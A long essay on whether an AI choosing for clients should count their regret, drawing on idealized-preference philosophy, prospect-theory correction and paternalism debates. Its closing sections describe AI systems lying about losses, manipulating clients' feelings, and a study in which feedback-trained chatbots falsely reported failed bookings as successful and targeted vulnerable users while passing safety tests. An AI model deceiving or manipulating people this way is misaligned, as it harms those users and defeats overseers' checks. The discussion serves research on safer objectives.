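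Brandt tests a desire by repeatedly confronting it with the relevant facts to see whether it lasts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) quotes his definition of an irrational desire as one that cannot survive "clear and repeated judgments about established facts". Loeb (1995), who discusses both Brandt and Railton, describes this process as roughly the greatest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic.

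Suppose a person who refuses 1B spends a month reminding themselves every morning that the gamble does at least as well on 99 tickets out of 100, that losing would not mean they had chosen badly, and that regret would not bring the money back. Some people would stop expecting to feel much regret, and so would stop refusing 1B. Others would still expect to feel awful if they lost. They would also still want to avoid feeling awful, since no fact about the odds is a reason against wanting that.

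Of these tests, Brandt's is the most favorable to leaving regret out, but it has a problem even for people whose regret fades. The client has not been through the month of mornings, so if the AI gives them what their treated self would want and ticket 1 comes up, the untreated client feels the regret. Philosophers call this sort of error the conditional fallacy, which is defining what is good for someone as they are by what would be true under conditions that change the very thing at issue. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed his own theory to escape it.

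In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no lapses in choosing means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information, because he has it all, but he may well want A to look for some.

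Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would soon make him better. He also takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids, even though Lonnie's tastes are part of the reason he wants the wrong drink.

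A+ may likewise feel no regret himself but still take A's into account, just as a doctor who can take penicillin safely will still keep it from a patient with an allergy. Knowing how bad A's regret would be, A+ wants A to take the sure million whenever the regret would subtract more than 2 units. If it would subtract only 1.5, he would want A to gamble, so only some refusals to gamble pass Railton's test. A+ also knows how far A could change. Suppose A could get over this kind of regret through an effort that subtracts 1 unit, and each later choice of this size then brought 0.02 units more. A would make up the loss after 50 choices, so A+ might want A to start on the effort now and take the sure million in the meantime.

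Railton concedes that A+ may be unable to set his own desires aside entirely when he imagines being A. Someone who has forgotten what regret is like might underrate it. But on Railton's account, facts about A determine what is good for A, and A+ only responds to those facts. An AI designer could investigate them directly by finding out how bad the regret would be and how long it would last.

Lonnie is an easy case in one respect, because he wants the milk in order to feel better. A+ has fewer grounds for correcting A's preference if A cares, for its own sake, about not having turned down a sure thing, since there is no further goal that the preference fails to serve. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, focuses on such intrinsic interests and argues that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

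### The argument for leaving regret out

With idealized preferences in hand, the case for exclusion can be set out in steps.

1. An AI that chooses for someone should choose what is good for them.
2. What is good for someone is what their idealized self would want for them.
3. The idealized self would drop the regret aversion and make no allowance for it. When it ranks options for the actual person, that person's regret counts for nothing.
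4. An objective that gives regret any weight will sometimes rank options differently from the idealized self.
5. So the AI's objective should leave regret out.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Someone can accept the whole theory of idealized preferences and still reject this premise. The usual considerations in its favour support only the weaker claim that an informed and clear-headed person may have no regret of their own to avoid, because they can see that losing a good gamble was not their fault. They might still consider the regret of someone who cannot see this, or who sees it and feels terrible anyway, just as parents who are not afraid of the dark leave a light on for a child who is.

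Giving in to regret may make it stronger in some people, and an advocate might argue that a wise adviser would therefore refuse on principle. But the adviser would have to weigh this effect with the other facts about the actual person, and it justifies ignoring the regret only if the later benefit exceeds the present pain. An advocate might also argue that a life governed by regret is a poor one, whatever the person thinks of it. This argument relies on an outside standard of good living, which premise 2 was supposed to make unnecessary.

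The more promising defence is that informed people would perhaps expect so little regret that leaving it out would change very few choices. Exclusion would then be a convenient approximation, most plausible for small sums and least plausible for the lost million. Designers would need to justify it with evidence about how much regret people actually feel, rather than by appealing to an idealized self.

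### Doubts about the informed self

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues against premise 2 and calls the full-information approach unworkable. His argument concerns how anyone could come to know what very different lives are like from the inside. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper, distinguishes two models. In the serial model, the informed self lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them. In the amnesia model, it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers the memories at the end.

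Both models have problems with a single lottery. Someone who has lived through ticket 1 fifty times has got used to it and no longer knows how it feels the first time. Amnesia keeps every loss fresh, but then the selves disagree. The one who has just lost wants nobody ever to take 1B, while the one with five million cannot see why anyone would object. The theory still needs a way to combine their judgments.

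Gwern answers that Sobel asks too much. Any moral system will err somewhere, and Sobel's argument is much weaker if the informed self may err too. A commenter on the outline adds that where informed selves recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. In the lottery, if every reasonable way of informing the person puts the disutility of regret above 2, they should get the sure million, and if every way puts it below 2, they should get the gamble. If the estimates run from 1 to 4, there is no fact about which option the informed self would want. But then there is no corrected preference to replace the person's own, so the AI can't use idealization to justify overriding it.

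Railton anticipated this worry. He points out that we are often confident about how one new belief would change a desire, and that a long series of such small changes might lead all the way to A+. That works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls a big "if". The order could easily matter here, since someone who spends an evening with a ruined gambler and then studies the odds may end up more cautious than someone who studies the odds first.

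Rosati's objection applies even if there is exactly one informed self. Becoming fully informed might change a person so much that they would have no reason to accept what their informed self wanted for them. One reply is that people are often glad when better information changes what they want, and that they defer to surgeons without wishing to resemble them. But they defer about some things more than others. *On the limits of idealized values* denies that idealized values give anyone a privileged and authoritative standard, but allows that people can choose to treat various hypothetical selves as authoritative to different degrees. A client might trust the informed self about the odds and how long regret lasts, but not about whether to mind losing.

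An argument by the philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern's outline, helps explain why that is a sensible place to draw the line. We check the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If whatever it showed were the right time, checking would be pointless. How much regret a person will feel does not depend on their forecast, so it makes sense to correct the forecast. But if things are good for people because they want them, as preference theories hold, there is no independent fact against which to check their desire to avoid regret.

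### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed an AI objective of this kind in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act on those wishes where they agree. Gwern suggests that objections to full-information theories may also apply to this proposal. Another commenter distinguishes the proposal from those theories, because Yudkowsky's AI would ask idealized people which ethical theory to use and would not have to measure the quality of a life by their verdicts. Idealized people might well tell it to leave regret to each person's own judgement.

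The proposal could count for or against regret. Extrapolating towards the people we wish we were would remove the regret aversion of anyone who is ashamed of it. But the proposal also requires people's extrapolated wishes to agree, so if some people would give up their regret aversion on reflection and others would keep it, the AI has no mandate to take 1B for everybody. Designers would also have to choose between what extrapolated people want for themselves and what they want for people as they are now. Brandt and Railton differ on this choice.

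### What a correction can delete

Correction is also an issue for systems that companies already train on human judgements. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, apply the theory of collective decisions to such training. They observe that people who give feedback do not have the consistent preferences that the methods assume. Correcting for this would seem to require a model in which some quirk of behaviour hides the person's "true" values. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether those values correspond to anything real, whether the correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback.

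The lottery shows how correcting for regret could lose information. An AI that has seen only one refusal of 1B cannot tell whether the person has a regret cost above 2 or has no regret and gives $5M a utility below 1.1. Suppose the person simply does not value the extra $4M that much, but the AI attributes the refusal to regret and discards it. It keeps using a utility of 1.3 for $5M, so it picks 2B from the second pair of options for someone who would rather have 2A. A correction meant to remove only regret has then overridden a preference about money.

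Firms could also abuse this kind of correction. A firm that earns more when its clients hold riskier investments has a motive to classify their caution as bias, and it could present ignoring their stated preferences as correcting a known error. If the firm had to keep each original refusal alongside the corrected preference, its clients could at least see what it had changed.

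## A method for correcting risky choices, and the charge that it imposes ends

An AI that acts on corrected preferences needs a way to calculate them from the choices a person has made. The most developed method comes from health economics, where doctors and administrators often have to decide for patients using only a few survey answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, designed it for people who advise or act for a client. Behavioural economists now widely use versions of it.

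### Measuring how bad an illness is

Suppose a doctor wants to know how a patient rates life with a painful knee on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In one standard method, the doctor asks what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be exactly as good as living with the painful knee. If the patient maximizes expected utility and answers 70%, life with the painful knee has a utility of 0.7. In another standard method, the doctor describes a gamble, such as an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, and asks which state of health would be exactly as good. The two methods should give the same utilities, but Sugden (2022) explains in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that people usually appear more averse to risk under the first.

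Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. A patient who hears the first question treats living with the knee as the starting point and death as a loss. If the knee's true utility is 0.7 and losses get 2.25 times the weight of gains, a typical estimate, the patient will accept the gamble only if the chance of full health is at least 84%. A doctor who relied on that answer would reject an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. But when asked the second question, the same patient would rate this operation as equal to a state with a utility of 0.8, which is better than keeping the knee.

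To deal with such conflicts, the analyst first fits prospect theory to the client's choices to estimate their utilities, loss aversion and probability weights. The analyst then keeps the utilities, resets the loss aversion and weights to neutral values, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. When Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tried this correction on people's valuations of health states, it greatly reduced the gap between answers to the two questions. Sugden takes this as evidence that loss aversion causes the gap, but not that the corrected figures are anyone's true utilities, since that depends on what one decides to call true.

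Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather go through the inconsistent answers with the client. They offered the correction as a fallback for cases where the data are "quick and dirty" and someone still has to decide. Infante and colleagues illustrate such a case with a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's old survey answers.

### The correction applied to the lottery

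Prospect theory scores gambles without losses in the same way as Buchak's theory, but with weights from a curve that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. The curve gives a 99% chance a weight of about 0.91, an 11% chance 0.195 and a 10% chance 0.186. With the usual utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3, 1B is worth 0.91 × 1 + 0.186 × 0.3, or about 0.97.

| | With the person's weights | After correction |
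|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 2A | 0.195 | 0.11 |
| 2B | 0.242 | 0.13 |

The person takes the sure million in the first pair and the gamble in the second, as most people do. Going from certainty to 99% lowers the weight by 0.09, while going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.009. The correction replaces the weights with the real probabilities, which restores the score of 1.02 and picks 1B. An AI that used this method would study the person's attitude to risk and then take the same gamble as an AI that had counted only money.

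Regret can also enter the fitted model as loss aversion. Suppose the person thinks of the sure million as already theirs. Drawing ticket 1 is then a loss of 1 unit, and if losses count 11 times as much as gains, its value is 1 − 11 = −10, the same as in the running example with a regret penalty of 10. Resetting loss aversion to its neutral value of 1 removes the regret and returns the value of ticket 1 to 1 − 1 = 0.

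Bleichrodt and colleagues make an exception for clients who have intrinsic reasons for minding a loss more than they would welcome an equal gain. They count this loss aversion as part of the client's genuine utility, and want to remove only the loss aversion that depends on how the question is worded. Regret over a lost million seems to fall under this exception, because it would hurt however the offer was worded. But an analyst who has only a record of choices cannot easily tell the two kinds of loss aversion apart.

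### Means and ends

Means paternalism overrides a person's choice of means to serve their own ends. Ends paternalism overrides what they ultimately care about, for their own good. A taxi driver is a means paternalist if they ignore a passenger's directions because the bridge is closed, and an ends paternalist if they drive the passenger to the gym instead of the pub.

Many economists who dislike paternalism accept it when it concerns only the means to a person's ends. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, explains why this exception is tempting. One reason for leaving people alone is that they usually know better than officials what is good for them, but this is truer of their goals than of, say, the likely effects of a drug. Another is that it is insulting to have someone else decide how one should live, and an official who accepts a person's goals and helps achieve them shows that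 person more respect. Using prospect theory to correct choices looks like this milder paternalism, because the fitted utilities seem to represent the person's ends and expected utility theory seems to supply the best means to them.

Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that expected utility theory is the right standard of rational choice and that prospect theory describes people accurately. She then sets two conditions for overriding someone's choice of means. Whoever does it must have a reliable way of finding out the person's relevant ends, because otherwise they can't tell whether the interference serves those ends. They must also be confident that they know better means to those ends than the person does, because otherwise they can offer no benefit that would make up for interfering. She argues that using prospect theory to correct choices generally meets neither condition.

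### What the fitted utilities leave out

People can care about a gamble itself as well as its payoff. They may enjoy the thrill, dread the wait, or want a high chance of not losing anything. A utility function over sums of money cannot represent these ends. An analyst can add them to the description of outcomes, but only after learning that a person has them, and Thoma doubts that choices alone will reveal this. She imagines two people who make the same choices and so fit the same model. One cares only about money, while the other cares about the probability of avoiding a loss as an end in itself. The correction might help the first person, but it disregards something the second person wants.

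The same thing can happen with regret. Suppose two people both choose 1A and 2B. One would feel no regret but treats a 1% risk of getting nothing as if it were 9%. The other weighs the odds accurately but would feel regret that lowers their utility by 5 on ticket 1. Both value 1B at 0.97. An analyst who sees only these choices and describes outcomes only in terms of money will fit the same weights to both people, and the corrected AI will gamble for both. For the first person, this is arguably means paternalism, since they want money and are overreacting to a small risk. For the second, it is ends paternalism, because avoiding that regret is one of their ends.

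More choices would help tell these two apart. Regret depends on what people find out, so the analyst could ask whether the second person would still refuse 1B if they were going to see the winning ticket whichever option they chose. Someone who only misweighs the odds should give the same answer whether or not they will see the ticket. But an analyst who fits prospect theory to a standard set of gambles does not ask this question. The question also would not detect a person who minds having turned down a sure thing whether or not it ever hurts.

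Thoma has a further doubt about the utilities, which would remain even if people cared about nothing but money. The figure of 1.3 for $5M is supposed to measure how much the person wants the larger prize, but it may also include some dislike of taking chances. A few studies provide some evidence against this. In them, utilities from prospect theory matched those that people gave when they rated how strongly they preferred one thing to another with no risk involved. Thoma points out that the studies cover few kinds of gamble. One used only gambles with two possible prizes, both gains. The evidence supports the method's measurements of how people value money, but does little to show whether they value anything else.

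### More than one sensible way to pursue an end

Thoma illustrates her second objection with the Cookie Monster, who wants each cookie as much as the one before. He can have 47 cookies for certain or a coin toss between none and 100. The toss averages 50 cookies, but he takes the 47, and he would keep preferring the certain cookies until the offer fell to 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, wants cookies just as he does, but she takes the toss and would be indifferent only if she were offered 50 for certain. Neither seems to be making a mistake, since they want the same thing and just go about getting it differently.

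Both can also obey every axiom of expected utility theory. The Cookie Monster only needs a utility function that puts 45 cookies halfway between none and 100. This function correctly predicts his choices but no longer measures how much he wants each cookie. So the axioms do not require people to be risk neutral about subjective value, that is, to rank gambles by the average of how much they want the results. Anyone who thinks rationality does require this needs a further argument, such as Pettigrew's claim that ordinary expected utility gives the best estimates of how well an option will turn out.

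Making the Cookie Monster take the toss respects his love of cookies, but it is no better a way of satisfying that love than his own choice. Thoma compares this to making a traveller take the right-hand road when they would have chosen the left-hand one, which is just as good. Correction by prospect theory interferes in the same way with everyone who is cautious. Even if 1.3 correctly measures how much the person in the running example wants $5M, they could become consistent by taking the safer option in both pairs. The correction treats the whole difference between them and a risk-neutral chooser as a mistake, although their breach of the axioms shows at most that some of it is.

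For people whose choices do break the axioms, Thoma proposes a less interventionist method. The analyst looks for the expected utility model closest to the person's actual choices among gambles, and departs from those choices only as far as consistency requires. In her example, someone values each extra dollar equally but is very wary of risk, and prospect theory represents this wariness as probability weights and loss aversion. The original correction removes both, so the person would choose by average winnings. The closest-fitting model keeps much of their caution by giving them a utility function that flattens out as the sums get larger.

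The two Allais choices alone don't determine which model is closest to the person. A consistent model takes either both As or both Bs, so it matches one of the person's choices but not the other. When Savage revised his own Allais choices, he decided which one to change by considering a third choice. With the sums used here, that choice is between $1M for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5M, which is the first pair restricted to tickets 1 to 11. Savage preferred the certain money. The person in the example would too, because a 10 in 11 chance has a weight of about 0.72, and 0.72 × 1.3 is about 0.94, which is less than the value of 1 for the certain million.

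A model that always chooses the safe option now matches the person's choices in two cases out of three, while the original correction matches only one. On this small sample, Thoma's method therefore selects the sure million and departs from the person's choice only on 2B. More questions about long shots could reverse this result, so the analyst should ask about gambles like the ones the AI will face.

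### The inner rational agent

Savage felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing made his third choice the right one to consult, and that a different train of thought might have led him to accept both gambles. They doubt that he had any hidden preference to find.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who correct preferences picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The correction is supposed to remove the shell's effects and reveal what the inner agent wants. But psychologists have no account of how such an agent would reason. Infante and colleagues test the idea on a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine him with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory, all the information there is and complete self-control. He now knows exactly what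 cake does to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but that may not settle which he values more. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front.

They ask a similar question about the Allais choices. Someone who gives a 99% chance a weight of 0.91 behaves as if they believed the risk of winning nothing was 9%. Yet the experimenter has just told them it is 1%, and they would repeat the right figure if asked. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well, but that doesn't show that people choose by calculating expected utilities and getting some of the probabilities wrong.

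Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that economists who believe in underlying preferences face a dilemma. If the corrected preferences are already in people's minds, then everyone who makes the common Allais choices is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If the corrected preferences are only idealized, they may have little to do with what people care about now.

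A defender of correction can drop the idea of an inner agent and define corrected preferences as consistent ones. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it no longer supports 1B in particular, because a person who always chooses the safe option is also consistent.

### Judging choices by rules of thumb

The philosopher Daniel Hausman once defended the correction of preferences against Infante and colleagues, but in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022), he agrees that the idea of an inner agent should be abandoned and looks for a standard outside the person's preferences. Factual mistakes are still easy to identify. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks from a cup without knowing that it is poisoned, and by her own preferences she should not have. Hausman's friend Mary is a harder case. She is close to being diabetic and knows the risks of sugar, but takes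 a second helping of chocolate mousse one evening and regrets it the next morning. Hausman does not think that policymakers can establish which day's preferences are the true ones. He calls the second helping a mistake because so much sugar is bad for most people like her, which anyone can know without knowing her true preferences.

Such rules of thumb might justify correcting some regret aversion. "People with decades until retirement should hold some shares" is a reasonable rule, even though some of them will regret it in a bad year. It is much harder to find a rule that supports choosing 1B. "Take good odds" does, but "don't risk a fortune you already have for one you don't need" is at least as sensible, and it supports taking the sure million.

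Hausman also considers the rules a questionable basis for coercion but good enough to justify a nudge, which steers people while leaving them free to choose something else. Putting the fruit at the front of the cafeteria is a nudge, and so is having an AI list 1B first and wait for the client's answer. If the AI takes 1B before the client answers, the client can no longer have the sure million, so Hausman's argument does not cover that case.

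Even a nudge can reduce people's freedom to plan their own lives, as Barnes (2024) argues in *Repudiated Preferences*. She imagines a student who likes tinkering with electronics and would have become an apprentice electrician if his school had not steered everyone towards university. He has lost some of that freedom even if he is later glad he went. Barnes would instead direct nudges at preferences that people themselves repudiate. By that standard, an AI might steer a client away from regret aversion if the client is ashamed of it, but not if they stand by it.

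### What a defender of correction can still say

Sometimes no choice can respect everything a client has said. If the unconscious patient's survey answers conflict, any treatment will go against one of them. Li, Li and Wakker (2014) argue more generally in *If nudge cannot be applied* that paternalism cannot always be avoided, though they expect the argument to remain controversial.

Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, offers the best defence of the 2001 method. He suggests reading it as regularisation, which means making a person's answers fit a consistent model because the decision-maker needs one, without claiming that the person made any mistake. Private citizens may take one choice at a time and not care whether their choices fit together, but someone who decides for others owes them consistent reasons. Sugden mainly has public health systems in mind, but he thinks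 the same could apply to a financial adviser who turns a client's answers to a risk questionnaire into an expected utility model. An AI that invests for people is in much the same position.

Regularisation is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that the AI knows what the client really wants, only that the AI has to settle on something consistent. But then it is hard to see why the AI should settle on preferences that leave out the client's caution. Sugden mentions the alternative of fitting an expected utility model directly to the person's choices, which Thoma recommends, and says that it might match those choices better. He leaves open which method is preferable.

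The designer also has to decide what counts as an outcome before fitting anything. Sugden describes regularisation as having the desirable feature of leaving already consistent preferences alone. If outcomes are described narrowly, without regret, 1A and 2B are inconsistent and something has to change. If the description includes regret, a person whose regret explains both choices is already consistent, so there is nothing to regularise. The defence therefore cannot justify leaving regret out, because a correction is needed only after the designer has left it out.

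The original correction is most convincing for a client who actually misjudges small risks. Some clients, on learning that they had been treating a 1% risk like a 9% risk, would be embarrassed and take the gamble. Others would answer that they had understood the 1% but minded throwing away a million dollars. Bleichrodt and colleagues would prefer to discuss this with the client. An AI usually can, unlike a doctor whose patient is unconscious, so it has much less excuse for relying on a quick, rough method.

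## Leaving regret out to remove a motive for manipulation

A designer can accept that a client's regret is painful and reasonable, and still want to leave it out of an AI's objective because of how the AI might reduce it. An objective that penalizes felt regret rewards the AI for avoiding choices that people regret, but also for stopping people from regretting the choices it makes. This reason for excluding regret doesn't depend on any claim about what is good for the client, so the doubts about corrected preferences don't apply to it.

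### Managing the feeling instead of the choice

When the AI counted a regret of 10 for drawing ticket 1, it scored the gamble at 0.92 and took the sure million. Now suppose the AI can reduce the regret. It might bury the loss deep in an annual statement, claim that someone withdrew the sure million before it could accept, or console the person skillfully. If this cuts the regret from 10 to 1 and lowers the person's expected utility by 0.005, the gamble scores 1.02 − 0.01 × 1 − 0.005 = 1.005. That is higher than the score for the sure million, so the AI takes the gamble and acts to reduce the regret.

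The designer presumably listed regret in the outcome description so that the AI would take the sure million for people who want it, but counting regret does not guarantee that choice. With regret down to 1 unit, managing it is worth up to 0.01 to the AI in expectation. The AI needs to manage the regret only if ticket 1 comes up, so it could then use up a whole unit of the client's utility doing so, as much as the lost million was worth.

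Lying to someone is worse than consoling them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) finds that definitions of manipulation differ between medicine, politics and law but share the idea of influencing someone's decision through deception or trickery. By that standard, the story about the withdrawn offer is manipulation if it keeps the client from, say, dismissing the AI, while truthfully telling them that they lost a good bet is not. But the objective rewards the fall in regret however the AI causes it. If a lie cuts the regret to 0.5 for the same cost, it scores 1.01, and the honest talk scores only 1.005.

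A designer could instead deduct points for having declined a sure million, which consolation can't change. But this suits only people who mind having declined the money as well as the regret they feel about it.

### Giving no credit for effects on the mind

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more general remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Regret also fits, since people learn from some of it and a good liar can remove most of it.

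A diagram with arrows from causes to effects can show whether an AI has a motive to influence something. The AI has such a motive if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to the AI's score. One way to remove this motive is to score each action as if the thing had stayed as it would have been under some default action, so that the AI gains nothing by changing it.

They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent whose score assumes the person is still standing there takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, this agent takes the short path, because it can respond to a change it had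 no motive to cause.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that leaving the delicate thing out of the score is not enough. Suppose the client makes the final decision and would refuse the gamble. The AI that counts only money scores 1.00 if they refuse and 1.02 if they accept, so it can gain up to 0.02 by persuading them. Its score leaves out regret, but the client's fear of regret still keeps it from scoring higher. Leaving regret out therefore removes one motive for manipulating the client and can leave another in place.

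Cutting links in the diagram is more precise than leaving regret out, but the designer has to decide which links to cut. The designer can cut every link between the AI and the client's regret, with the sure million as the default action. The AI then scores the gamble as if the client would not regret losing it, which gives 1.02, the same as when it counts only money. Alternatively, the designer can cut only the link from what the AI says or conceals to what the client feels. The AI then still counts 10 units of regret for losing the gamble, but it gets no credit for making the client feel less of it.

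| | Money only | Regret counts | Regret counts, but no credit for managing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gamble | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gamble and manage the regret | 1.015 | 1.005 | 0.915 |

In the last column, the AI takes the sure million and has no reason to manage anyone's feelings. This is a serious problem for the simple safety argument. The danger comes from rewarding the AI for changing the feeling, and a designer can stop doing that and still have the AI consider the feeling when it chooses between the options.

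One drawback of this method is that someone has to estimate the regret of 10 without relying on anything the AI has done to change it. When an AI acts over several steps, experiments alone cannot establish how much of an effect passes through one causal link. Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximations, such as simulating what a trusted policy would have done, assuming the delicate state follows its usual course, or freezing it at its present value. An AI that gets no reward for easing regret will also not console a client who has lost, unless the designer makes consolation a separate task that the client can request.

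Removing an AI's motive to manipulate people does not stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated service that recommends articles, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it did not stop the drift, and tastes shifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the thing it protects is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. An AI whose objective leaves out a client's regret has no reason to choose its messages for their effect on that regret, but a blunt message may still deepen it.

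### Objectives for people whose preferences change

An AI can also change what people want, which raises the question of whose preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice then eats badly and feels fine about it, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

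An AI that serves the same client for years has a similar opportunity. Getting over regret can be worth the effort after enough choices, so Railton's informed adviser might recommend it, but the AI could start reducing the client's regret without asking.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's preferences (past, present or future) they use to judge the result. An AI judged by the client's feelings at the end has a strong incentive to console them or lie to them. If it is judged by their feelings at the start instead, it goes on protecting them from regret after they have stopped minding it. Using the client's initial preferences also doesn't always prevent harmful influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and an AI that serves this original ambition makes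 him a poet and keeps him one, even though he would hate the life once he had it.

Carroll and colleagues place Farquhar and colleagues' method among the objectives that judge by the preferences people would have had without the AI. The method gives up the chance for the AI to help people improve those preferences. A stricter rule accepts a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. If doing nothing means that the client takes the sure million, this rule forbids the gamble, because the version of the client with a regret of 10 scores it at 0.92. Forbidding the gamble is right here, but the rule often allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

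Designers could try to avoid the problem by having the AI plan less far ahead. An AI that plans one step at a time has no reason to spend years changing a client's attitude to regret, but it may still choose clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. The training method MONA combines a short horizon with an overseer's approval of each step, so that the overseer can supply the foresight. *MONA* (2025) includes a proof that ordinary training gives an AI a motive to control all later states and rewards, while this method limits the motive to the current step and the approval for it. An AI trained this way would gain nothing from a client being calm next month. But if the client is the overseer, the AI would still gain from sounding soothing now, so the overseer should be someone who can see what the client can't.

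Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should limit how they do so. The AI would try to improve a person's well-being within those limits. One of them concerns how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end, which brings regret back in as a constraint. A client who draws ticket 1 would clearly rather have had the million. The AI could stay within the limit by taking the million for them, or by taking the gamble and making sure they feel content if they lose. The constraint therefore works only if another one stops the AI from manufacturing that contentment. Kanwal and Tran also propose restricting manipulation and the distortion of beliefs.

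*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a system that gradually writes its own goals into its users' preferences, so that those goals look like the users' own. For example, a client might stop minding losses after two years of gentle messages from a firm that earns more from risky investments. Goodin used the phrase to mean nearly the opposite, cleaning up preferences before acting on them.

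### What systems learn from users' reactions

The most detailed evidence on how likely this is comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers used these ratings to train the chatbot, over repeated rounds, towards whatever earned approval. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy, bookings, advice on risky behaviour, and politics.

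The booking conversations most resemble a lost gamble. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggested that they might not want to make the trip.

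Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognize them from clues about their character and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. A firm could therefore train a system that lies to its most trusting clients and see nothing wrong in its average behaviour.

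The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social role, could reasonably say that an adviser should report losses honestly however the client feels. That is a good rule, but the booking experiment shows how a system trained to please people can follow such a rule and still defeat its purpose.

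These results also show that a designer can leave regret out of the outcome description and put it back by accident. Clients who have just lost a million dollars will probably rate the AI poorly, so a firm that trains the AI on those ratings is training it to reduce regret, or at least complaints. A designer who excludes regret for safety must also exclude customer satisfaction, or find a way to stop the AI from raising it dishonestly.

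Telling an AI that clients dislike regret is probably less dangerous than rewarding it for reducing their regret. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports tests of leading models on six tasks with different kinds of incentive. Incentives built into the structure of a bargaining task and a committee task changed the models' behaviour. Instructions that restated a goal the model already had made little difference, with estimated effects between 0.01 and 0.08. In one of these tasks, the model sorted a person's email and was told that its performance depended on how much attention the person gave to their main work. So the safety argument applies mainly to what an AI's training or task rewards, and much less to a sentence about regret in its instructions.

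Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real users. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human raters on factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and talking people out of regret may be easier or harder than fooling them about an answer.

Even if chatbots turned out to be poor at changing how people feel about a loss, they could still prevent regret by hiding the loss. Even a client who is hard to persuade cannot regret a loss they never learn about.

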